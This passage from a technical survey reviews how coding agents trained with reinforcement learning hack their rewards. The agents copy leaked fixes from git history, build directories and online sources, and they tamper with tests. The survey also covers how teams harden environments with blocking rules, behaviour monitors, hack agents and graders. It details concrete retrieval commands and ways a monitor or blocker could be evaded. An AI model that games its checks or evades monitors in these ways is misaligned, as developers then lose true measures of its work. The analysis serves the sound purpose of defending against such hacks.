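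To study the leak, the team trained another model, Qwen3-32B, in containers whose history they had not cleaned. They counted keywords in its rollouts that suggested a search of the full history and plotted the counts over training. They concluded that models tend to earn reward by looking at later commits.

A keyword count takes little compute, but it measures attempts, whether or not they succeed. It can also include honest work, since programmers often read a project's history to learn why code is the way it is. The count can rise just because rollouts get longer. The models Gui tested searched for the fix even when they could not reach it, so a matching run in cleaned containers would show how much of the searching depends on the fix being there.

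For evaluation, Xiao and colleagues switched to the newest SWE-bench containers. They cleaned their own training containers by the same method as SWE-bench's maintainers. They say that they "repeatedly confirm that our model does not exhibit any reward hacking," but they don't give the number of checks, the number of rollouts or the method.

Those details matter because a small sample can miss a rare hack. In the LeetCode experiments, the hack that took over began at a rate of 0.09%. A check of 300 rollouts would miss a hack that rare about 76% of the time (0.9991³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76). If the team reused its keyword count, the check would also miss any route to the fix other than searching git history. Xiao and colleagues don't mention other routes in their account of the repair.

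### Maco-RL's three kinds of copied solution

Cleaning git history is not enough if the container holds other copies of the code. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues), a November 2026 report from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes three kinds of copying. The team trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of task at once, including ordinary repository repair and CodeWorld, in which the model adds a feature to a project from a written specification.

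| Source of the copied code | Example |
|---|---|
| Later fix in git history | A Django task in SWE-bench Verified, during evaluation |
| Files left over from building the project | A CodeWorld task, during training |
| A second copy of the source directory | A task in FeatureBench, a benchmark of feature development, during evaluation |

In the CodeWorld example, the model copied the finished implementation from a build directory to where its own code should go. In the FeatureBench example, it had to repair some import errors after copying. The researchers also found target code in package archives and in the Conda package manager's cache.

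Feature-development tasks are especially prone to this kind of leak. A builder can make one by removing a feature from a complete project. If the builder has already installed the project, the installation may have copied the complete code to several other places. Deleting the feature from the main source directory and cleaning git history don't remove those copies.

Zhang and colleagues give unusually useful numbers for one early run. The model copied a solution in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts, and these made up 42.84% of the rollouts that earned reward. The two figures show how much copying helped:

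(0.4284 / 0.1233) ÷ (0.5716 / 0.8767) ≈ 5.3

A rollout with copied code was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as one without. Leaky tasks may also have been easier, which could explain some of the difference. But legitimate solutions to CodeWorld tasks were rare. In the initial screening for one experiment, a model failed all eight attempts on 2,559 of 3,096 tasks (82.7%).

Maco-RL compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. If one of eight rollouts copies the answer and the other seven fail, the copy has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.14. Training then reinforces only the shortcut, which is the situation Lu and colleagues warned about.

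Maco-RL's task selection could have made this worse. In the same experiment, a quarter of the CodeWorld rollouts went to tasks with no successes, and the rest went to tasks with at least one. The second group was much smaller, so each of its tasks received about 14 times as many rollouts on average. The project counts a success when the tests pass, so one copied solution would move a leaky task into the second group.

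Within that group, the sampler gives the most weight to tasks that the model solves about twice in eight attempts. A task solved once in eight has 88% of the maximum weight, and a task solved every time has about 1%. If the early run used this sampler, it would have sampled leaky tasks often while the model was learning to copy, and rarely once copying worked every time.

Zhang and colleagues removed the git history that exposed fixes, along with build files, installed copies of the target projects and duplicate source directories. They also protected the test files and restored them before grading, so that the agent's changes to them could not affect the result. They report how common copying was in one run but give no rate after the clean-up, so readers cannot tell how much of it the repair removed.

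They documented a different repair much more thoroughly. In the same project's office-automation tasks, a language model that helped grade the rollouts was too lenient about malformed tool calls. One rollout received full reward although the system had rejected 90 malformed calls over 144 turns. Soon after, malformed calls appeared in every office-automation rollout used for training, and reward collapsed.

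| Training failed at | Restarted from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 from the reward for each formatting error |
| Step 187, after renewed problems at step 146 | Step 130, then step 170 | Halve the response limit and cut turns from 150 to 50, then give zero reward at the first malformed call |

After the last change, training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. The two earlier repairs had lasted 76 and 57 steps, so 100 stable steps are encouraging, though not conclusive. The report describes the three repairs, why the first two were not enough, and what evidence the team had when it stopped, but it has no similar record for copied solutions.

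### From a pilot audit to grading in a fresh sandbox

*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a September report from Alibaba, covers a project that trained separate models for three broad categories of software and then combined them into one. The team first let agents work without restrictions in pilot rollouts and read the rollouts for leaks. The report describes in detail what they changed.

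The agents searched the repository's full history and read later commits, as in SWE-bench. They also reconnected the repository to its original online source, downloaded newer code, and searched public code-hosting sites for the fix. Cleaning the container would have stopped them from searching the history and reading later commits, but not from looking for the fix online.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish solution leakage from *verifier exploitation*, in which a wrong solution passes because the agent has interfered with the tests or the system around them. Their protections cover both.

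One safeguard screens problem statements before the agent starts. A language model writes each statement from the original issue and code change, and an automatic check rejects any that reveal file paths or code from the fix. Aleithan and colleagues found that such leaks were common when they audited SWE-bench.

The team's history clean-up follows all the steps in the earlier table, except that for training tasks it keeps tags from before the base commit. Some projects use these tags to work out their version number and won't build without them. For the main evaluation, the clean-up removes all tags. If the clean-up fails, the team discards the attempt.

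Grading takes place in a fresh sandbox:

1. The evaluator extracts the agent's changes to the source code as a patch.
2. It removes unsupported binary changes and known files that the container generated while running.
3. It starts a new sandbox from the same container image and resets the repository to the base commit.
4. It applies the cleaned patch and nothing else.
5. It adds the hidden tests and runs them.

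The agent may have edited the visible tests, replaced an installed package or left a program running in the background. None of this carries over to the new sandbox. The hidden tests are added only after the agent has finished, so it cannot read or change them.

In a fresh sandbox, code in the patch still runs alongside the tests, so it can interfere with them or detect them, as one of the attacks in Rajan's audit did. A fresh sandbox also doesn't stop a copied fix from passing, and neither does the isolated environment where CodeWorld grades patches.

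Zhao and colleagues therefore scan each complete rollout for signs that the agent looked up the answer online. These signs include searching for the target repository, trying to copy or update from it, downloading patches, and accessing the exact commit that contains the fix. This scan is a *behaviour monitor*, a check on the steps of a rollout that can lower its reward. A rollout with a confirmed retrieval scores zero, even if it passes the tests.

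They keep these attempts in the total when they calculate the model's score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, looks up the answer to 10 and fails 30. Its score is 60%. Leaving out the 10 lookups would raise it to 67%, and counting them as passes would raise it to 70%.

A score of zero for copied fixes could also discourage models from retrieving them during training, if the team applies it there before comparing rollouts. In a group of eight rollouts with one honest pass, one copied pass and six failures, the project's training method would initially give both passes an advantage of 0.86. Changing the copied pass's score to zero would lower its advantage to −0.14 and raise the honest pass's advantage to 1. However, the report describes the penalty mainly as a change to evaluation scores, so its effect on training is less certain.

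A scan also finds only the kinds of retrieval that its builders thought of, while blocking the network stops unfamiliar ones too.

### Closing the network

An *egress policy* sets which outside addresses a sandbox may reach. The simplest policy blocks everything, but many tasks need to download packages before their code will run. Builders can install these packages in advance or allow access to a short list of sites.

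In 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, chose the second approach for its stricter version of two public benchmarks. It denies network access by default and lets agents reach a short list of package registries through a proxy. Cursor calls this a best-effort control. Package registries hold later releases of many open-source projects, including some that contain the fix, so the proxy also has to block those releases.

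Cursor also replaces the whole git history with a single commit before the agent starts, then restores the original history for scoring so that the tests run as usual. This is simpler and safer than removing only later commits, but it also removes the earlier commits, which human developers use. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that models should be able to see past history for this reason. Cursor says that its restrictions keep agents from using their tools as they would in real work, and it prefers to test on private code where the restrictions aren't needed.

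When Cursor ran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual with the stricter settings, it found a growing gap between these scores and the standard ones. This fits the SWE-bench maintainers' impression that newer models use leaks more often. Some of the gap could also come from the restrictions blocking legitimate work, such as reading old commits or online documentation.

Some training projects restrict the network too. The Qwen team added a network blocker, and Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.6 blocks outside sources of the fix.

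Changing the sandbox cannot remove a fix that the model memorised from public code before reinforcement learning began. Zhao and colleagues note that performance on public repository tasks is sensitive to such memorisation. A model that recalls a memorised fix, like one that finds a leaked fix in the sandbox, can earn reward without new problem-solving.

### Older collections of training tasks

Many projects train on tasks that others released earlier. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith, SWE-rebench and the agent DeepSWE all appeared between December 2024 and July 2025, before the SWE-bench leak became public, so any protections they had at release could not have been a response to that discovery. Anyone who reuses the original containers should check them for later commits and leftover copies of the code.

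The right check depends on how the builder made the task. SWE-smith inserts new bugs into working code, so the solution is the original code. If the container's history includes that code, deleting all later commits leaves the solution in place. Replacing the history with a single commit, as Cursor does, would remove it.

Teams can clean borrowed tasks themselves, as Zhao and colleagues did. They took 3,675 of their 6,723 main training tasks from SWE-rebench V2, a later release in the same series, and applied their own history clean-up to their training tasks. Such fixes don't necessarily reach the original collection, however, and Zarov and colleagues found faults in environments that other groups had released.

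### Which leaks the projects closed, and how they checked

All of these projects addressed leaks through git history. Xiao and colleagues describe only that repair, so as far as the record shows, it was the first leak they closed. The other two training reports list several repairs without saying which came first.

| Project | Leaks closed | Evidence after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Later git history | Plans for easier public inspection of runs |
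| MiMo-V2-Flash | Later git history | Repeated checks that found no hacking, without numbers or method |
| Maco-RL | Git history, build files, installed copies, duplicate source directories | No copying rate after the repair |
| Zhao and colleagues | Problem statements, git history, online retrieval | A scan of every complete rollout, with zero for confirmed retrieval |

Each training report documents one cycle in which the team found leaked fixes and then changed the environment or the scoring. Only Xiao and colleagues say that they looked again and found nothing, which would complete a hardening round. Their claim would be stronger if they had described a search for unfamiliar exploits, because a model could copy code from a build directory, as in CodeWorld, without using any of the git commands that their earlier experiment counted.

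## Successive revisions reported by the Qwen team

Alibaba's Qwen team removed git history from its training containers, found that its model still obtained the fixes, and described its next steps in two reports. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, from early 2026, covers an open-weight coding model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. *The Verification Horizon*, from June 2026, covers reward design more generally. Its experiments on reward hacking in repository repair use a different model, the internal Qwen-Turbo.

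### Looking up the fix online

The team trained several specialist models and then combined their abilities in Qwen3-Coder-Next. It used reinforcement learning to train the software engineering specialist on repository-repair tasks, some from public collections and some it had built from GitHub. The reward depended mainly on completing the task, with penalties for running out of turns and for badly formatted tool calls.

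The team knew about the SWE-bench leak and removed remote links, branches and tags from each repository. Later in training, the model found other ways to get the fix. It tried to reconnect the repository to GitHub with `git remote add`, or to retrieve the commit history with `git clone` or `curl`. As far as the team knew, nobody had reported this behaviour before.

A sandbox without network access would have stopped all of this. The Qwen team decided against one because agents also need the network for legitimate work, such as setting up the environment, reading documentation and installing packages. Xiaomi later isolated its containers from the network for *MiMo-V2.6*, partly because other versions of a package can contain the fix.

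The Qwen team instead wrote a rule that blocks any tool call containing both a repository link and a network keyword such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. The system then tells the agent which action is prohibited.

The team plotted performance over training for one run with this blocker and one without. Without the blocker, the model learned to retrieve fixes with various git commands as it became more capable. With the blocker, the average rollout grew from 50 turns to 130, which the team describes as an emerging ability to work on long tasks. This growth is consistent with the model writing its own fixes, since looking one up should take only a few turns. But blocked calls and new attempts to retrieve a fix also add turns, so longer rollouts are weak evidence that the model stopped trying to look fixes up.

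The team reported that the blocker had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking, based mainly on a manual inspection of rollouts. They don't say how many rollouts they read. If they had read 100 and found no hacks, the true rate could still have been about 3%.

This is still a complete hardening round, because the team saw an exploit during training, changed the environment and checked again. They call the rule an "improved blocker", which may mean they had tried an earlier version, but they don't describe one.

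### What the blocking rule could miss

The rule checks the text of a single call, so it shares some weaknesses with Kevin's banned words. An agent could save a repository's address to a file in one call and pass the file to `curl` in the next. It could also install the newest release of the package it is meant to repair, which may already include the fix. That command needs neither a repository link nor any of the three keywords.

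In one example of hacking in *The Verification Horizon*, the agent requested a code change from a separate address that GitHub uses for patches. In another, it looked for the original issue through GitHub's search interface. A rule that matches only GitHub's main address followed by the project's name would miss both, though a looser rule might catch them.

A broader rule would also block more legitimate work. Some projects install a dependency from its GitHub repository, using a command that contains both a link and the word `git`. The team doesn't say whether the rule covers every repository or only the one the agent is repairing.

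It is also unclear whether the blocker was active when the team tested the finished Qwen3-Coder-Next, which solved about 71% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The protections the team lists for these tests are the removal of remotes, branches and tags. If the agents had network access without the blocker, Qwen3-Coder-Next and the models it was compared with could all have looked up fixes.

### Filtering out faulty tasks

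Many of the team's training tasks came from an automatic pipeline. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent turned changes on GitHub into 807,693 tasks, each with a script that determines whether a solution passes.

The agent that built the tasks also took shortcuts, writing some scripts that searched the source files for text from the fix instead of running the code. Such a script satisfies the usual check because it fails before the fix and passes after it, but it would also accept broken code that contained the right words. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model read each script and reject any that did not run the code. In a test on 320 GitHub changes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote scripts that distinguished broken from repaired code in 85.6% of cases, and scripts that also passed this second check in 75.6%.

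Even after these checks, some tasks had ambiguous instructions, unsuitable containers or tests that did not match the instructions. To find these tasks, the team built a quality judge, an agent that explores the container, reads the files and runs commands. It then decides whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for.

Human annotators found some striking faults in the tasks that the team used to test the judge:

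- The full instructions for one task were "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for bitwise operators.
- Another task referred to comments in a private Slack channel.
- A task about a failed import had tests for unrelated plasma physics calculations.
- One test expected an output message that contained a typo.

The judge was better at detecting unclear instructions than mismatched tests. On mismatched tests, the best version, which was given worked examples and the reference patch, had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 87.2%. If precision here means the share of approved tasks that the annotators also approved, about a quarter of the tasks that passed this part of the check had unsuitable tests.

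Faulty tasks were much more common among the tasks that an internal Qwen model never solved. A project that assumes its unsolved tasks are hard may therefore keep many that are impossible. For tasks on which every rollout failed, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using model judges to decide whether the task was difficult, unclear or broken.

Impossible tasks can also encourage hacking. If a test requires a typo from the developers' fix, an honest agent has no reason to write it, but an agent that copies the fix will pass. If that is the only passing attempt in its group, training strongly reinforces the copying. Dropping the task removes this incentive, even if the agent can still reach the fix.

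The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the filter. The model trained on filtered data did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team presents these results as training curves and mentions no repeated runs. It gives no hack rates for the two runs, so the experiment supports filtering as a way to train better models but does not show whether filtering reduced hacking.

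### Seven kinds of suspicious behaviour

In their work on reward hacking, the team used another version of Qwen-Turbo and an automated review of its rollouts on the training tasks. They had already removed later commits from the repositories and disabled network access for tasks that did not need it. The network restriction goes further than the approach they described for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

The review looked for seven behaviours. One rollout can contain several of them.

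| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing test settings or the test environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Basing decisions on how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
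| Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |

Only the last two behaviours had above-average pass rates. The team concludes that its changes to the environment had made the other five less rewarding. That is plausible, but an agent may also tamper with tests mainly when it is stuck on a hard task, in which case a low pass rate would be weak evidence about whether tampering works. Because GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, it would be more useful to compare rollouts with and without the behaviour on each task. The team doesn't report that comparison, or the pass rates for environments without the changes.

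The figure for retrieved solutions has the same problem. Overall, rollouts that retrieved a solution were about 1.2 times as likely to pass as the rest, but the benefit on a given task may have been greater if the agent mostly looked for solutions when it was stuck. In Maco-RL's early run, where honest solutions were much rarer, copying made a pass about 5.3 times as likely.

Some of the seven categories also include fairly ordinary work. As an example of test tampering, the team describes an agent that added a file to a project's test directory to reproduce a bug. Its instructions said it did not have to change the tests, but programmers often add such files, so a monitor that penalised every one would punish some honest work.

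The 4.32% retrieval rate shows that retrieval remained a problem for the team after they had cleaned the repositories and restricted the network. It does not contradict their earlier claim that they had effectively eliminated hacking, because it comes from a different model in a different setup, and they do not say whether the old blocker was still in use.

### The behaviour monitor

The team's next defence was a behaviour monitor that examines the whole rollout. It logs the agent's commands, network requests, git operations, the files it opened or edited, and its final patch. It compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original change on GitHub or opening a page that shows the merged fix. Each entry on the list specifies the evidence to look for, how the behaviour could leak the solution, and how the training system should respond.

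When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the system penalizes specific *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This can target the part of the rollout that went wrong, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

The team doesn't give the size of the penalty or say which tokens it covers. Suppose a rollout downloads a fix, copies it and passes the tests, and has an advantage of +0.75. If the penalty subtracts 1 from the advantage of only the tokens in the download command, their advantage falls to −0.25, and the model becomes less likely to write that command. The rest of the rollout, including the copied patch, keeps its advantage of +0.75.

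The developers of the Beam model took a simpler approach and gave zero reward to any passing submission that a model judge classified as a hack. This removes all credit for a copied patch, but also for an honest solution that the judge misclassifies. A token-level penalty can leave most of such a solution unpenalized.

The Qwen team kept updating the monitor during training. After each training interval, they sampled rollouts from the current model, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searched the sample for new shortcuts. The team added any that recurred to the list and used the updated list in the next stage of training.

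The team could harden the monitor many times this way, since at each interval it can look for new exploits and check the previous change. It revised the monitor repeatedly, but doesn't report the number of intervals, the patterns it added, or what the final review found. It is therefore unclear whether new exploits were still appearing when training ended.

### Results on three benchmarks

The team compared the monitored model with an unmonitored baseline on three versions of SWE-bench. A *clean pass* is a rollout that passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a *hacked pass* is one that passes but triggers it. The raw pass rate is the sum of the two. Each table cell shows the baseline's percentage, then the monitored model's.

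| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

With the monitor, the clean rate rose by about 20 points on average, while the raw pass rate fell by almost 8. Someone who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The raw pass rate was also misleading in the unmonitored run, where it could keep rising even as the clean rate fell sharply late in training.

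The 20-point rise probably overstates how much the model's ability to solve tasks without hacking improved. The clean rate counts every hacked pass as a failure, even if the model could have solved the task without looking up the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor flagged 51.49% of the baseline's rollouts, so the baseline's clean rate could not have exceeded 48.51%, however well the model programmed.

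Among the rollouts that did not trigger the monitor, the baseline did better on two of the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Baseline, pass rate when not flagged | Monitored model, pass rate when not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 48.2% | 50.4% |

This comparison is imperfect because the baseline may have looked up the answers to the hardest tasks, leaving easier ones among its unflagged rollouts. Still, much of the improvement in the clean rate may come from the monitored model attempting tasks that the baseline would have looked up, which is a worthwhile change in behaviour but does not require better programming ability.

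Running both models without network access would give a better measure of ability. The team disabled access during evaluation in a separate experiment on building whole projects from a specification, so that models had to rely on their own abilities. They report no equivalent test for the behaviour monitor.

### Whether a clean pass is an honest one

The team used monitoring both to shape training and to decide which passes were clean. If the monitored model learned an exploit that the monitor did not detect, the exploit would have received full reward in training and counted as a clean pass in the results.

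Undetected hacking would have to be common to explain the whole average improvement. If every clean pass by the baseline was honest, about a third of the monitored model's clean passes would have to be undetected hacks.

The fall in the raw pass rate, from about 69% to about 61%, also suggests that the monitor stopped some hacking. If the monitored model had replaced its old exploits with equally effective hidden ones, it would have kept passing about 69% of the time. It could still have been using a less effective exploit on some tasks.

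But Wong and colleagues, who checked for hacking independently of their monitors, found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training, because models learned to evade it. The Qwen team's monitor may be harder to fool than theirs, because a log records a download however the agent describes it, and the team kept adding patterns as the model changed. The model can still disguise a command, though, and the reviewing agent may miss an unfamiliar trick.

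People could settle much of this by reading a random sample of the monitored model's clean passes and looking for any use of an existing solution, whether or not it matched a known pattern. The team does not report an independent check like this.

### The argument against fixed verifiers

The Qwen team concludes from this work that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where the policy is the model in training. They reason that a computer cannot directly measure what a person wants, so tests and model judges only approximate it, and training rewards the model for satisfying the approximation. As the model improves, it either finds ways to exploit the gap or passes so often that the reward no longer separates good solutions from better ones. Developers must therefore keep improving the verifier along with the model.

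They also argue that existing verifiers involve a compromise. Tests take little effort to run and are fairly hard to exploit, but they check only part of what the user wants. Model judges also take little effort to run and can account for more of the user's intent, but a stronger model may learn to fool them. Expert review avoids both problems but takes too much labour for large training runs.

The team also supports its argument with Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This rules out a perfect verifier for all programs. But the theorem applies equally to programs by weak and strong models, so it cannot explain why a verifier would become less effective as a model improves. A project also needs to check only particular tasks, some of which have a limited set of inputs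 that tests can cover completely.

Qwen3-Coder-Next's specialist model started looking for fixes online only in the later stages of training, after the team had cleaned the local history. In work on web pages, models learned to write longer and longer code when judges scored them from screenshots, source code or both, but output length stayed stable when the judge operated the page in a browser. This shows that replacing a weak verifier can stop an exploit, but not that the browser-based judge would also need replacing later.

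The experiment on the behaviour monitor has the same gap. The team compared a run whose monitor they kept updating to a run without a monitor. Testing whether the updates mattered would require a third run, in which the monitor kept its original list of patterns. If hacking returned in that run but not in the one with updates, that would directly support the team's claim.

Revisions can also make a verifier worse. For the project-building tasks, the team revised the instructions for a model judge five times. Through the fourth revision, the share of tasks on which the judge picked the best solution rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, with one small dip. The fifth revision added more detailed rules, and the share fell to 59.6%. Because the team had unit-test results to compare with the judge's choices, it could identify the fourth revision as the best and keep it. Repeated repairs may also leave many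 exploits in place, as the hacker-fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues did on Terminal-Bench.

The need for constant revision also depends on the kind of exploit. The team argues that changes to the initial environment cannot fully prevent online retrieval, because retrieval depends on how the agent chooses to look for information. But an agent in a sandbox with no outside connection cannot download a fix, however capable it becomes, unless it breaks out of the sandbox. The argument for continual updates is much stronger for incomplete tests and lists of suspicious commands, where a more capable model can find cases the developers did not anticipate.

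## Attacking the environments before training: MiMo-V2.6

A team can find some of these cases before training starts by having a model attack the environments. Xiaomi did this for MiMo-V2.6 and described the procedure in October 2026. It trained the family's two models, Flash and Pro, on a mixture of tasks, 68% of them coding. For the earlier MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi had described only removing later git history.

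### Hacks from early experiments

In early experiments, MiMo tended to hack the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* gives five examples from repository repair, in which the model searched for the published fix.

| What the model did | Project and method |
|---|---|
| Installed a newer release and read its source code | pytest, with `pip install pytest==5.4.3` |
| Downloaded a newer version of one file | Astropy, with `curl` |
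| Copied the latest repository | Matplotlib, with `git clone` |
| Read the history of the bug report | Django, on the project's ticket site |
| Checked which newer releases existed | Sphinx, with `pip index versions sphinx` |

All five need the outside network. The pytest example is the kind of command that the Qwen team's blocking rule could miss.

Xiaomi turned cases like these into examples for *mid-training*, a phase between general pre-training and reinforcement learning. In each example, MiMo reviews its faulty reasoning, rewrites the step where it went wrong, and continues from the task description. The rewritten step keeps the original mistake recognisable and states the correction explicitly.

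Xiaomi reports that the examples improved the model's alignment but gives no measurements. The examples may make a hack rarer at the start of reinforcement learning, but in the LeetCode experiments even a hack that was very rare at first became dominant because it earned reward.

### Cleaning the containers and closing the network

Some leaks come from validating a task. To show that the tests pass with the reference patch, a builder has to apply the patch, build the project and run the tests. If the builder does this in the container that the model will later use, traces of the solution can remain after the patch is removed.

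Xiaomi therefore deletes build logs, test output, leftover patch files, and any programs or bytecode the build produced. (Bytecode is compiled source code that a programmer can often turn back into something readable.) It also deletes caches outside the repository. Xiaomi keeps the third-party packages the project needs, because the project must still build without a network connection. It also keeps the git history up to the base commit.

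Xiaomi then closes the container's network, which blocks all five routes in the table. The agents can use only what is already in the container. Xiaomi also instructs them not to retrieve existing solutions.

A closed network doesn't help if the container holds a copy of the answer. That risk is higher for one of Xiaomi's task sources, in which agents choose a feature of an existing codebase and build a task around it, so the finished code existed before the task, as in Maco-RL's CodeWorld.

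### Four audited attempts and eight reruns

Xiaomi also had a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent then received all four attempts together, with the problem statement, the tests, the reference patch, the test results and the complete logs. It first worked out what a correct solution requires and whether the tests check for it. Then it judged each submitted patch and compared its verdict with the reward.

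A patch that passed but looked wrong suggested a gap in the tests, while one that failed but looked right suggested that the tests were too strict or that something had gone wrong when they ran. Xiaomi used these disagreements to choose tasks for further review, which is sensible given how often Rajan's model judge was wrong. Xiaomi doesn't report how many tasks the auditor flagged or how many needed correction.

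The same four attempts served as a first search for hacks. If the agent hacks a given task in 10% of attempts, four attempts will miss the hack about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Exploits that work in many environments are much easier to catch. If a hack appears in only 1% of attempts but works in 1,000 environments, the 4,000 attempts in those environments should contain about 40 examples.

Xiaomi required the eight reruns for tasks with a reference patch to detect unstable tests. The reruns can miss occasional failures, since a test that fails at random 5% of the time will pass all eight runs about 66% of the time. They also can't detect the systematic errors that did more damage in the controlled experiments, because a test that always accepts the same wrong program gives the same result on every run.

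### The hack agent

After preparing the environments, Xiaomi gave them to a *hack agent*, a model instructed to find exploits so that the team could fix them. The team showed it examples of exploits from the early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project. The agent checked each environment for these exploits and searched for new ones.

The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had neither seen in training nor covered in its clean-up. The team extended the clean-up and the access restrictions, then ran the agent again. It kept finding more weaknesses, so the team repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

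*MiMo-V2.6* clearly documents successive rounds of hardening and gives a reason for stopping. Its description implies at least three rounds of fixes, because the first search and at least two later ones found weaknesses. It charts the share of environments found hackable over the rounds, but the text gives neither those shares nor the total number of rounds, so it is unclear whether most of the weaknesses disappeared after the first clean-up or persisted until near the end.

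Each clean-up could also have broken something that an honest solution needs. Xiaomi does not say whether it repeated its reference-patch check after each round.

### What the failed attacks prove

The final search shows that one agent, with the instructions and time it had, found no exploit that Xiaomi recognised as successful. A stronger agent might have found more, as happened when Rajan switched to a stronger attacker. Xiaomi doesn't identify the model behind its hack agent or say how many attempts the agent made in each environment.

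Training is also a much longer search for leaks than most teams can run beforehand. Suppose one environment still has a leak, and the hack agent has a 20% chance of finding it in its final search. When the environment comes up in training, the model makes 16 attempts. Even if each attempt has only a 5% chance of finding the leak, the chance that at least one will is about 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56).

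A clean result is stronger evidence against an exploit that many environments share than against one in a single environment. If the leak remained in 100 environments and the agent had a 5% chance of finding it in each, the agent would miss it in all 100 less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the searches are independent, but an agent that never checks the cache holding the leak will miss it in every environment.

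The result also depends on what counts as an exploit. Xiaomi used the agent's findings to improve cleaning and access restrictions, but does not mention adding tests in response. An environment with no copy of the solution can still reward a wrong patch if its tests are weak. For that problem, Xiaomi relied more on the audits of the four attempts.

The stopping rule covers the environments as they were at the final search, and outsiders later found solutions in coding tasks that Xiaomi released.

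### Checks during training

Xiaomi kept looking for hacks after training began, regularly auditing rollouts and using the findings to clean the environments further and restrict access. The audits let the team respond to shortcuts the model discovers only as it improves. Xiaomi doesn't say how often it ran the audits, how many new exploits it found, or whether later rollouts confirmed that each change worked.

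These audits run outside the training loop, so they can't correct the rewards of rollouts that the model has already learned from. A second check, an online grader, examines groups of rollouts before the model learns from them. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

The grader is a language model that receives the repository and all the attempts at one task. It starts with a summary of each attempt, then reads the parts that need a closer look, compares the patches with the code, and runs its own checks where necessary. It first determines whether any passing solution relied on a leaked or outside answer. Solutions confirmed to have done so get zero reward before the training code computes advantages.

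The grader also ranks the remaining passes by quality. It considers whether the approach suits the problem, how precisely the patch implements it, whether the changes are minimal, whether they cause side effects, and how well they fit the existing code. Each pass receives a weight, and the better ones get a larger share of the group's positive advantage:

new advantage = original advantage × weight / average weight of the passes.

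Suppose a group has four rollouts. A solves the task honestly, B copies the developers' fix, and C and D fail. The table shows their advantages when only the tests matter, when the grader confirms the copying, and when it misses the copying and ranks B above A.

| Rollout | Tests only | Copying confirmed | Copying missed, B ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest pass | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.46 |
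| B, copied fix | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.54 |
| C, failure | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| D, failure | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

If the grader confirms the copying, the group's mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so training discourages B and reinforces A more strongly.

The last column uses weights from Flash's training, 1 for a top solution and 0.85 for a single solution in the middle tier. With these weights, ranking by quality may reward an undetected copy of the developers' own fix more than an honest solution, because the developers' fix is likely to be small, precise and consistent with the rest of the code.

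The correction is weaker on hard tasks. If B were the only rollout in the group to pass, the tests alone would give it an advantage of +0.75. After the correction, all four rewards would be zero. The training code drops groups in which every rollout fails, so training would neither reinforce nor discourage the copying.

If the grader's output is unusable, for example because the grader omitted a passing rollout from its ranking, the training code keeps the original advantages. B would then keep its +0.50. Xiaomi doesn't report how often this happened.

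The correction may not apply to every coding task either. For some tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi instead wrote scoring criteria in advance and multiplied the test reward by two scores, one for the solution and one for the agent's behaviour. A low behaviour score could reduce the reward for copying, but Xiaomi does not describe an automatic zero for these tasks.

### The grader's cost and accuracy

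Dong and colleagues first used Claude Opus 5 as the grader, which took about 2,000 seconds per group. They replaced it with a version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro from before reinforcement learning, which took about 600 seconds. They say the replacement maintained good accuracy but publish no error rates for detecting hacks.

Xiaomi spent about $330,000 on grading, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million it spent on Pro's reinforcement learning. Much of that paid for ranking solutions, not just for catching hacks.

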